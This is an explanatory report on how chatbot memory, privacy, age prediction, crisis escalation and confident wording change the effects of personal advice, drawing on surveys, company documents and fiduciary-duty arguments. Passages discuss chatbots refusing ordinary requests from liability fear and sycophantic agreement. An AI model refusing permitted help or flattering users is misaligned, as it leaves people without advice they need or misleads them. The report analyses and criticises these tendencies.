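# How memory, privacy, age settings, crisis escalation and confident wording change the effects of AI advice

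## The five design choices and how AI advice reaches a decision

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies offer them as general assistants, and many people also ask them about personal decisions, such as whether to see a doctor, how to pay off a debt, or whether to leave a job or a partner. The effect of the advice depends partly on whether it is correct, and also on how the company has designed the chatbot. Five design choices directly shape this effect: whether the chatbot remembers the user, how the company handles private data, whether minors get a separate version, how the chatbot directs users to human help, and how confident its answers sound.

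### The same answer for two people

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether they can stop taking an antidepressant. It tells both of them that they can probably stop if they have felt well for some months, but that they should lower the dose over several weeks and tell whoever prescribed it. One is a 45-year-old woman with a family doctor. She books an appointment and arrives with better questions. The other is a 15-year-old girl who has fallen out with her parents and has told nobody at school that she takes the pills. She does not want to ring the doctor her mother chose, so she works out her own schedule for lowering the dose without telling the doctor.

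The same reply helps the woman and puts the girl at risk. The advice carries more moral weight in the girl's case. The moral weight of advice is how much is at stake for the person advised and how much responsibility for the outcome falls on whoever gives or shapes the advice. (Ethicists also use the term for how much a being's interests count.) More is at stake for the girl because nobody will notice if she gets worse. People dispute how much responsibility the company bears for her, and part of the dispute is about what it knew, or could have known, about who was asking.

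Both rely on the reply. Reliance means acting on advice, or changing one's judgment because of it. Overreliance means relying on advice that is wrong or unsuitable for the person. The girl overrelies on a reply that might well pass a fact-check, so a test that grades answers only for accuracy would not detect her overreliance.

People in situations similar to hers do use these products. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, describes users who turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The high-stakes requests in those conversations included questions about medication doses.

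### The model and the product

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation. On its own, it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The company builds a product around the model, and through that product it decides what information the model receives, who may use it, what the servers store and who gets an alert.

When the girl sends her question, the product combines it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. It may also add notes from earlier conversations or data from a health app. The model generates a reply from all of this. Filters may then block or change the reply, and the product may add a hotline number beneath it. *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, describes system prompts and output filters as ways to steer a chatbot away from harmful replies.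 Once the girl reads the reply, she still has to judge it, perhaps check it with somebody, and decide what to do.

Changing only the information a model receives can change what people do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. UK adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, about health, careers or relationships. For about half of the people who received advice, the researchers gave the model their demographic details and questionnaire answers. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of that half reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose details the model did not have. The difference is small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about eight percentage points. Both groups used the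 same model, and only the information it received differed. In a commercial chatbot, the product team controls that information.

### What each choice does

Persistent memory is a product feature that saves notes about a user or past conversations and places some of them in the model's input in later conversations. The user sees replies that refer to things she mentioned weeks ago, and she can usually turn the feature off. If the girl wrote last month that she could not sleep and felt hopeless, memory gives the model a reason to answer her differently from the woman. Stored information can also mislead. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces a feature that connects medical records to ChatGPT, includes a warning that a medication may remain on a user's list after the user has stopped taking it. Advice on lowering the dose would then be based on a dose the user no longer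 takes.

Privacy design determines what data the company stores, for how long, who can see it and what else the company does with it. Users see these choices as permission prompts and settings pages. In OpenAI's health feature, ChatGPT by default asks permission before using connected records. OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on those records or use them to target advertising, and to delete synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Information already in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT can also create memories from what a user types in a health conversation, but not directly from the connected records, so different rules apply to what the girl types and what a hospital uploads.

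Such rules affect advice by changing what people are willing to disclose. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They found that 18% use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Among people who use chatbots for health, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. A girl who suspects that her parents can read the chat may leave out her age or how she feels, and the model will then answer without that information.

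Some companies give minors a separate experience, with stricter rules on content, fewer features and sometimes controls for parents. OpenAI, for instance, restricts its health feature to logged-in users aged 18 and over. To apply such rules, a company has to sort its users by age. It can ask for a birth date, check a document, or use age prediction, which estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18. If the system mistakes the girl for an adult, she gets the adult's reply, and if it mistakes the woman for a teenager, she may not get a plain answer to an ordinary question. FPF points out that the methods of establishing age also differ in how much assurance they provide and in the privacy risks they carry.

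An escalation path is any route by which a product sends a user to human help or alerts a human about the user. The user may see a suggestion to call a pharmacist, or the number of a crisis line. Some products also scan conversations for signs of danger and can notify a parent or a staff member, and the user may not see this happening. A path helps only if the user is able to take it. "Tell whoever prescribed it" works for the woman, at least during office hours. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. For the girl, the same advice would send her back to the mother she is avoiding, and a text line or a school nurse might serve her better.

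How confident the prose sounds is also a design choice, though a less obvious one. A reply can read "you can stop" or "you may be able to stop, but I'm not sure without knowing more about you". The second version contains hedging, wording that signals doubt. The company influences the wording through training and the system prompt, but the user sees only the words. OpenAI lists explaining uncertainty among the things its GPT-5.5 Instant model does better than earlier ones. Hedging might lead the girl to ask somebody, or she might skip over it, as she skipped the advice to contact the prescriber.

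In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the chat format itself. They argue that a search engine displays a range of sources, whereas a chatbot typically gives a single response that looks complete, which hides the alternatives and rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute. If they are right, a few cautious phrases would not fully undo the authority the format gives a reply. Their paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and experiments are needed to establish how far a given wording sways readers.

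The choices constrain one another. A company that wants to alert a parent has to know that the user is a minor and keep the parent's contact details, so it collects more private data. If the girl learns that such alerts exist, she may write less about how she feels, which leaves the system with less information for deciding whether to send one. Memory creates a similar privacy problem, since every note that could help the model recognise a vulnerable user is also a record that someone else might read.

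### How many people ask for personal advice

Nobody has an exact count of chatbot users. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), an earlier OpenAI study counted separate logins, and browser cookies for visitors who had not logged in, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts exactly this way.

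Surveys avoid the double counting but rely on what people remember and admit. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Twenty percent of all adults used them for medical advice. Good Morning America also reported 20%, but as a share of chatbot users only.

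Four months later, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, a larger share than in the earlier survey. Some of the increase may reflect growth in use, but the question had also changed, from "medical advice" to a list that included understanding lab results and getting information quickly. A quarter of adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the item closest to a decision. Nearly all of the health users found the information at least somewhat helpful, which measures satisfaction rather than whether the advice was right for them.

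The share of chatbot use that counts as personal advice depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic used a narrow one. Its researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. Requests for facts or general opinions did not count. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or 6% of the filtered sample. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

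OpenAI's categories are much wider. Its *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, reports that about 70% of consumer use is outside work and 49% of messages are "asking". In a later description of its usage data, OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions at work, at school or in personal life. That definition covers a question about the date of a battle as well as one about a divorce. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that a narrower category from the 2025 study, conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accounted for only 1.9%.

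Anthropic's 6% is therefore the best single estimate of how often people ask for personal advice, meaning "what should I do?", though Claude's users do not represent the population. A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people, because somebody who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets may once ask about a lump. Luettgau and colleagues, drawing on earlier surveys and usage data, estimated that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 300 million people a week asked health-related questions, though many of those questions will have been requests for an explanation rather than for help with a decision.

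### Kinds of evidence

These figures do not show what people did after they closed the chat. Anthropic's researchers found that 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but they could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise. Evidence on the five design choices comes from several kinds of work, each covering a different part of the path from question to outcome.

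| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Arguments | What a company owes its users if one accepts certain premises; they cannot establish how often harm occurs. |
| Company documents | How a company describes its own product, including counts that only the company can make and outsiders can seldom check. |
| Tests of models | What text a model produces for prepared questions under controlled conditions, with no real person acting on it. |
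| Experiments with people | Whether a feature or a wording causes a change in reliance, among volunteers and within limits that research ethics sets. |
| Outside tests of products | What the whole product did for a tester, for example one posing as a teenager, on the day of the test. |
| Surveys | What people report doing and believing, which may differ from what they do. |
| Court records | What the parties alleged or disclosed and what a judge decided; a complaint on its own gives one side's account. |
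| Case reports | That a particular outcome followed the use of a chatbot in one person's life, without showing how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. |

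## Arguments about what a company owes the people its product advises

People who give advice have stricter legal duties than people who sell things. A shop has to sell a bathroom scale that works, but a doctor who advises the buyer on losing weight has to put the patient's interests ahead of her own. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty, meaning that someone entrusted with another person's interests must act loyally and carefully for that person. Trustees, lawyers and investment advisers owe it too.

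The legal duty of loyalty does not currently extend to conversational AI, as Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, and few legislators have tried to extend it. In May 2026, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills by the US consumer group Public Citizen, had more than 80 entries. Only one, a North Carolina bill that had not passed, was labelled "Duty of Loyalty". Several philosophers and lawyers nevertheless argue that chatbot companies owe their users something similar, morally if not yet legally, partly because of how the product is designed.

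### How design can amount to an undertaking

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, makes the most detailed case in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). He writes about assistants that people return to over weeks or months. His argument begins with the company's control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, all of which the company can change later. These choices affect the user's mental health, time, attention and ability to make decisions.

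Users cannot check whether the company makes these decisions in their interest, because they have no access to its training data, internal tests or monitoring systems. They can change a setting, withhold information or stop using the product, but none of these steps protects them from a choice the company made for reasons unrelated to their welfare. Someone who has spent months telling an assistant about her health and adjusting it to her liking also loses more by leaving than a new user would, and depends more on the company's judgement.

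Lange accepts that control alone does not create a fiduciary duty. Employers have discretion over things that matter greatly to their employees, but they are not fiduciaries. The duty also requires an undertaking, in which one side commits itself, through words or conduct, to serving the other, who then has good reason to depend on that commitment. Some legal roles, such as trustee, are fiduciary. In other cases, a court decides whether an undertaking existed by looking at how the two parties dealt with each other. Lange places chatbot companies in this second group and argues that they make the undertaking through the design of their products. An assistant built for advice or companionship is made to seem attentive to the user and concerned for her, and every exchange encourages her to rely on it.

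Suppose the chatbot remembers that the 15-year-old who wants to stop her antidepressant was sleeping badly last month, and asks how she has been since. Nobody at the company has promised her anything, and the terms of service may deny that the product gives medical advice. On Lange's view, the company has still invited her trust and so cannot disclaim the responsibility that comes with it.

Three factors indicate how strong an undertaking is. The first is purpose, since a product built for emotional support or sensitive advice invites more reliance than a tool for a single task. The second is how much the product encourages disclosure and personalisation, and the third is how long and how continuously the company designed it to be used. Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing. Once a product meets the threshold, every duty applies, and the same three factors determine how much each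 duty requires. He thinks a general-purpose assistant easily meets the threshold if somebody has used it for months, written custom instructions for it and given it a lot of personal context.

Persistent memory therefore strengthens the undertaking as well as changing the advice, because it invites disclosure and lengthens the relationship. But because Lange's argument emphasizes duration, it may not apply to the girl at all if she asks her question in her first conversation, although she is in as much danger then as she would be after a year. The moral weight of the advice depends on her circumstances, which can be serious before any relationship has formed.

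### What the duties would ask of each design choice

Lange derives four duties from the undertaking. Loyalty means acting in the user's interests and not putting the company's first. Care means using competent, informed judgement in decisions that affect the user, including finding out what a competent adviser would need to know. Candour means telling users the facts they need to protect themselves. Good faith means using authority only for purposes that fit the relationship and the user's reasonable expectations of it.

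A company can breach these duties without hurting anyone. Lange compares such a company to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary could not rely on her judgement when she invested. Likewise, a company that could detect a pattern of harm among its users but does not look for one has failed in its duty of care, whatever it would have done with the knowledge.

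For memory, the main duties are candour and loyalty. Lange includes changes to memory among those a company should announce in advance, with reasons users can evaluate. Loyalty concerns what the company uses memory for. There is no conflict if engineers adjust it to make the advice fit the person better, but if they do so to make people come back on more days, the company is letting its own interest shape a feature that affects the user's judgement.

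A company's duty of care can conflict with privacy, because the company has to monitor users to detect some harms. Harms such as a growing dependence on the chatbot can build up too slowly for a user to notice, and only the company has the data that would reveal them. Lange concedes that a duty to know is also a form of power over the user. He also anticipates that a company could evade this duty by building a system that cannot detect harm and citing privacy as the reason. He would accept such a system if the real motive was to protect privacy, but not if it was to avoid knowing about harm. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, so he asks for written records that independent reviewers can examine. He does not settle how far monitoring should yield to privacy when a company honestly wants both to detect harm and to protect privacy.

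Separate treatment of minors comes under good faith. A company may change the product to comply with the law or to prevent abuse, and Lange counts legally required protection of vulnerable users among these reasons. When the company acts only on its own view of what is good for a user, he asks for a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that leaves the choice with the user. If age prediction wrongly places the 45-year-old woman in the teenage version, she would be entitled to know under candour, even where the law requires the sorting.

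A company owes its users both care and candour in how it escalates concerns. Care requires a written procedure for what happens when monitoring finds something worrying, with named people responsible for it. The company must also be candid about when the product intervenes, and disclose any change in that threshold. Before the girl writes anything that might trigger an alert, she needs to be able to learn whether it could reach her mother.

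The closest guidance on confident wording is Lange's discussion of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user beyond what the facts support. Lange argues that warning people about this tendency at sign-up fails because they forget the warning or assume that the current conversation is an exception. The assistant therefore has to be candid in the conversation itself. By the same reasoning, a notice at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot can make mistakes does little for a reader whose answer sounds certain.

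### Divided loyalties

Lange builds on an older proposal by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. Balkin introduced the idea in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) as a way to protect digital privacy without violating the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) summarises its later form, in which companies that collect people's data owe them confidentiality, care and loyalty, and anyone who receives the data from those companies must accept the same duties.

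The best-known attack on Balkin's information fiduciary proposal is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by the law scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019). They agree that the big platforms do harm that calls for a legal response, but doubt that this proposal is the right one. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog, called it "flawed—likely beyond repair". In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, Khan and Pozen take Facebook as the main example. They argue that its directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Its paying customers are advertisers. Unlike a doctor, it does not exercise professional judgement on anyone's behalf, and people do not need to hand over large amounts of personal data to use a communications network. Khan and Pozen also fear that a fiduciary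 label would distract from stronger measures against the companies' market power.

Some of this applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot that answers a question about tapering off a drug does offer something like an individual judgement, and it needs personal information to do this well. Many chatbot users also pay a subscription, which gives the company a reason to keep them satisfied, though what satisfies users can differ from what is good for them. The point about advertising depends on the company. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) state in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from three US advocacy groups, that Meta has already started using chat logs for targeted advertising.

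The conflict between users and shareholders is the more serious problem, and Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, offers the best answer to it. Corporate law requires directors to keep the company within the law, so if the law gave users fiduciary rights, directors would have to respect them, even at some cost to shareholders. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its clients at the end of 2020, already owes those clients fiduciary duties while its directors owe duties to its shareholders. Tuch adds that the law often imposes a fiduciary duty precisely because the temptation to serve oneself is strong. He grants that a strict version of the duty could force these companies to make big changes to how they do business and lose some of their income.

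Tuch's answer works only where a legislature or a court has made the duties binding. The duties Lange describes are moral, and companies would carry them out through internal structures, for example by separating the staff who are responsible for engagement figures from the staff who design what affects users. As long as the duties remain voluntary, a board can still put revenue first, so Khan and Pozen's objection still applies.

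Lange acknowledges another difficulty. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can shield one from the other. In a commercial assistant, he argues, engagement is closely tied to what training optimises, and current methods struggle to separate the two. Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate such a conflict if she can, neutralise it if she cannot, and give up the activity if neither works. Applied strictly, that last step would end some existing products. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, consider a substantive duty of loyalty that demands less than a full fiduciary obligation.

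### Whether the terms of service can settle it

A company might answer all of this by pointing to its contract with the user. Some legal scholars, including Easterbrook and Fischel (1993) in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, hold that fiduciary duties are only contract terms. They argue that nobody can write a contract that covers every decision an adviser or manager might face, so courts fill the gaps with the terms the parties would have chosen if bargaining cost nothing. If the parties did write a term, courts apply it. On this view, a sentence in the terms of service such as "we are not your adviser" would remove the duties.

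Some law supports the contract view. Laby (2008), who rejects that view in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, acknowledges that a trust document can allow a trustee to buy the trust's own property, which would otherwise be self-dealing. But Laby also collects cases in which courts found fiduciary duties despite a detailed contract. In 2005, for instance, New York's highest court let a company that was selling its first shares sue Goldman Sachs for breach of fiduciary duty. The bank argued that the two had dealt at arm's length as commercial parties, but the court said they might have created a relationship of higher trust than their contract alone would produce. Even Easterbrook and Fischel accept that company directors cannot contract out of the duty of loyalty.

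Lange relies on these cases when he argues that a product's design can bind a company to a duty its terms disclaim. Other cases in Laby's article give Lange less support. Customers of a stockbroker can neither write a full contract nor easily monitor the broker, yet most US courts do not treat the broker as a fiduciary when the customer has the final say over each trade. Chatbot users also have the final say over whether to follow the advice. To find a fiduciary relationship, one Pennsylvania court that Laby quotes looks for overmastering influence on one side, or weakness, dependence or justified trust on the other, and does not consider reliance on someone's superior skill enough.

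By that standard, a court might treat the two people with the same question differently. The woman has a doctor and uses the chatbot to prepare for an appointment, which looks like ordinary reliance on skill. The girl has nobody else, so a court could more plausibly find dependence. The court would still have to decide whether a friendly, well-informed manner amounts to an undertaking. This is the weakest step in Lange's argument, since salespeople are friendly too.

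### Human-like advisers and the user's own choices

Erickson reaches a similar conclusion but bases the duty on human-like design rather than on data collection, as Balkin does. Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it makes its product appear to understand people and to be competent to advise them. Erickson says the chatbot must act in the user's best interests and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, a platform that has taken money from payday lenders should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. The company should not pass on what users type without their explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. (Judges have begun to address the separate question of whether chats are confidential in court.) The chatbot should also admit uncertainty on complex questions and gently challenge a user's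 impulses, even if that shortens the conversation.

One reply is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that the duty would fall on the company, and that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, adapts to its user's psychology and offers guidance on every part of life.

An adviser who must serve a person's best interests may start to overrule what the person wants, which would limit their autonomy. Erickson gives the example of someone who asks for the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse to answer because vaping is bad for health. Erickson thinks the agent should answer, mention the risks, and refuse only egregious requests. Erickson would also consider how severe, likely and sudden the harm would be, and whether it would affect other people, but does not say how much weight each factor should get.

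Lange protects autonomy more firmly. He imagines a company that revises its assistant to push back against users more often because it believes this is better for them. The company announces and explains the change, and expects to lose business. Lange still finds a breach of good faith, even if the company is right about what is good for people, because the users never authorised it to change the assistant to fit its own idea of what is good for them. Erickson wants an agent to change its behaviour towards a user who shows signs of distress. On Lange's account, a company that added such a feature to an existing product would need a genuine safety reason or the users' consent.

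The autonomy objection is weak against candour or loyalty, because telling a user about a conflict of interest, or about what the product remembers, gives her more control over her decision. The objection is serious against a broad reading of care, which could justify constant monitoring and frequent refusals. It is weaker for a 15-year-old than for an adult, but a company should still weigh a teenager's interest in keeping a conversation from her parents before it alerts them.

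### Foreseeable harm and continuing control

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), a group of ethicists based mostly at Oxford, make an argument that doesn't depend on a special relationship between a company and its users. They start from the ordinary moral duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. They compare novelists, video-game developers and chatbot companies. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe could not watch people read the book or alter their copies, but a game developer can monitor players and change the game to a limited extent. Riot Games, for example, built systems to detect and respond to abusive behaviour in *League of Legends*.

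Chatbot companies can monitor conversations as they happen, find patterns across many users and change the product quickly. When the makers of the companion app Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they cut back the chatbots' capacity for erotic role play. A company can predict that some users will form attachments and that some will mention suicide, even though it cannot predict what a particular user will do after a particular reply. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm, even when nobody at the company intended the harm or could have predicted the exact words.

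The test is what a prudent company could anticipate, and a company can anticipate some risks from the product's design before it reads any conversations. This answers a possible objection that the argument rewards ignorance, since a company that monitors less also foresees less.

Much of the paper concerns companion chatbots, which Voinea and colleagues analyse as fictional characters whose makers blur the line between fiction and reality. That analysis fits the girl asking about tablets poorly, since she is not playing make-believe, but the arguments about foreseeability and control apply to her case without it. The paper's recommendations are harder to apply to her. Voinea and colleagues suggest limiting memory and personalisation to reduce emotional attachment, but memory might be the model's only evidence that the girl is at risk. They also recommend restrictions on use by minors, automatic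 detection of distress and regular outside audits.

The most practically important objection concerns people with no other source of advice. A company that fears blame for foreseeable harm can protect itself by refusing to answer. The woman would then ask her doctor, but others could not easily do so, including the Claude users who told the chatbot that they could not reach or afford a professional. If the chatbot refuses to discuss how to come off an antidepressant, the girl may stop taking it abruptly. That can be more dangerous than lowering the dose slowly, and the company could foresee this harm too.

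Voinea and colleagues allow for this objection. They accept that a company may have to withdraw a product that keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, and they would weigh the remaining risk against the product's benefits and the availability of safer alternatives. For a person without alternatives, the same risk may be worth accepting. So the argument from foreseeable harm, applied consistently, also makes companies responsible for needless refusals. In practice, companies are under pressure to refuse, because a lawyer can show a court the transcript of a bad answer, while a refusal leaves little evidence of harm.

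The model bill by Winters and colleagues would increase that pressure. It treats chatbots as products and makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. This is nearly the reverse of Lange's approach, in which a company can be at fault even when nobody is injured. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove what the company knew or intended, which outsiders can rarely do. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to avoid risky topics, including those on which people most need help.

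### A formula for tracking what design changes

The formula below helps to keep these effects separate. It is a way to organise the question, not a finding, and nobody has measured all its terms.

**Expected harm = chance the advice is wrong for this person × chance the person follows it × severity × chance that nobody catches it**

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the second term is the chance that a person follows advice that is wrong for them. The first term is specific to the person because tests of models with user profiles have found that safety depends on who asks.

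As a made-up example, suppose the reply about antidepressants has a 5% chance of being wrong for the woman and a 40% chance of being wrong for the girl. Each has a 50% chance of following it, and the severity of a mistake is 10 on an arbitrary scale. The chance that nobody catches the mistake is 20% for the woman, whose doctor would probably notice it, and 90% for the girl. Multiplying these numbers, the same reply has an expected harm of 0.05 for the woman and 1.8 for the girl, which is 36 times as much.

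The design choices affect different terms, and each can have effects in both directions. This table lists possible effects that follow from the arguments, and experiments have to establish their size.

| Design choice | How it can lower expected harm | How it can raise expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The advice is less often wrong, because the model knows the person's situation. | The person follows it more readily, because it feels personal; an out-of-date note can also make it wrong. |
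| Strong privacy protection | The advice is less often wrong, because people disclose more. | Mistakes go uncaught more often, because the company can see less. |
| Separate experience for minors | Severity falls, because the product withholds the riskiest help from teenagers. | An adult in the wrong group gets unsuitable advice; a teenager may move to a product with no safeguards. |
| Escalation paths | Somebody catches the mistake, or help arrives before the harm becomes severe. | The advice is more often wrong, because users who fear an alert say less. |
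| Hedged wording | The person follows wrong advice less often, or checks it with somebody. | The person follows it more often, if a careful tone makes the reply seem more trustworthy. |

A lower chance of wrong advice can be offset by a higher chance that the user follows it. Suppose memory reduces the girl's chance of receiving wrong advice from 40% to 30%, but the more personal tone raises her chance of following it from 50% to 80%. Expected harm then rises from 1.8 to 2.16. Memory would reduce expected harm only if it brought the chance of wrong advice below 25%. A test that measured only accuracy would show an improvement in either case.

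A smaller increase in how often people follow advice would be easier to offset. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the reported rate of following advice was about four points higher when the model had personal details (78% against 74%). If that gap were real and applied equally to wrong advice, the details would need to reduce wrong advice by only about 5%, in relative terms, for people to follow no more of it than they would without them. A chatbot that has remembered somebody for a year might increase the rate by much more than one 20-minute conversation did.

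The formula leaves out benefits, so a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero, even if its users went without help or acted on worse advice from elsewhere. A fair measure would compare the outcome with what would have happened if the person had not used the chatbot. The formula also leaves out wrongs that don't result from bad advice. A company that leaks a girl's medical history, or designs its product to keep her using it, adds nothing to the total as long as the advice is sound.

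## How age prediction and crisis alerts work, by the companies' own account

To treat minors differently from adults, or to alert a relative in a crisis, a company needs detectors, which are programs that estimate facts about a user it cannot observe. OpenAI cannot see whether a user asking about antidepressants is 15 or whether she is in danger, but it has what she types, the birth date she gave and how she uses her account. The companies' documents describe how these detectors work but give no error rates.

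### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Before it had a working age prediction system, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict. If the system is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, that person gets the under-18 version by default.

OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction by December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system combines a user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI does not disclose how much each signal counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system tends to mistake parents and teachers, who may ask a lot about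 homework, for teenagers.

The estimate can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult's account may move to the teen version after months on the ordinary one. She then gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. Until she does, the account keeps working with the teen protections on.

Adults can confirm their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, which OpenAI says Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but never the images. It stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed the user's age, so adults who don't want their habits analysed have to show a selfie or ID to another company.

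In January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly classified as minors would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its help page, however, adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the ordinary version, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

The rules for how the model should talk to teenagers came first. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should put their safety first, encourage offline relationships, be open about what they can expect, and treat them neither as small children nor as adults. It should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating, dangerous substances and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The last is close to the girl's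 situation, since she plans to lower her dose without telling anyone. OpenAI describes the principles as intended behaviour, so they aren't evidence of what the model does when she asks.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT built around these rules. It runs in the same app and switches on automatically when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that the user is under 18. Its content limits resemble the earlier ones and cover graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting.

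The larger change is in how the chatbot relates to the user. OpenAI had already restricted romantic role play for minors. Now ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also suggests breaks and repeatedly reminds users that they are talking to an AI. If these rules work, teenagers should be less likely to follow advice merely because it seems to come from a friend.

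Other settings may work against them. Torney and Radesky note in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Writing for Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, they argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally regardless of how the model's replies describe its nature. They raise this as a question for testing and report no result.

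Much of the launch concerned schoolwork. In Study Mode, ChatGPT responds with guiding questions and steps instead of a finished answer, and a new reminder directs teenagers to it when they seem to be looking for a shortcut. A teenager or parent can also set study hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says that study hours do not block access, unlike the quiet hours a parent can set.

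Quiet hours are one of the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings the parent can then change, including voice, image generation, the sensitive content filter and saved memories. The teenager cannot reverse these choices while the accounts are linked. By default, memory is on and the teenager's chats are not used for training. A worried parent might well turn memory off, which would remove notes that could help the model recognise that the teenager is struggling.

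Parents cannot read the conversations. The teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a notice. The controls therefore depend on her consent, which a teenager who has fallen out with her parents may never give. Torney and Radesky add that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. They want OpenAI to disclose how many families have linked their accounts.

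These documents don't make clear how the teen version would answer the girl's question. OpenAI's lists of restricted content do not mention prescribed medicines. The company has started publishing tests of its models against standards for under-18s, in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. A question about lowering a dose fits none of these well. Her safety would depend on whether the model applied the general principles to a request that looks ordinary.

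### How other companies handle age

Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. Users confirm that they are 18 or over when they sign up, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes systems that look for signs of younger users and disable their accounts. If the girl mentions her age in a conversation, a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, flags it for review. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude app also receives age information from the phone's app store in some US states, where new laws require the stores to share it.

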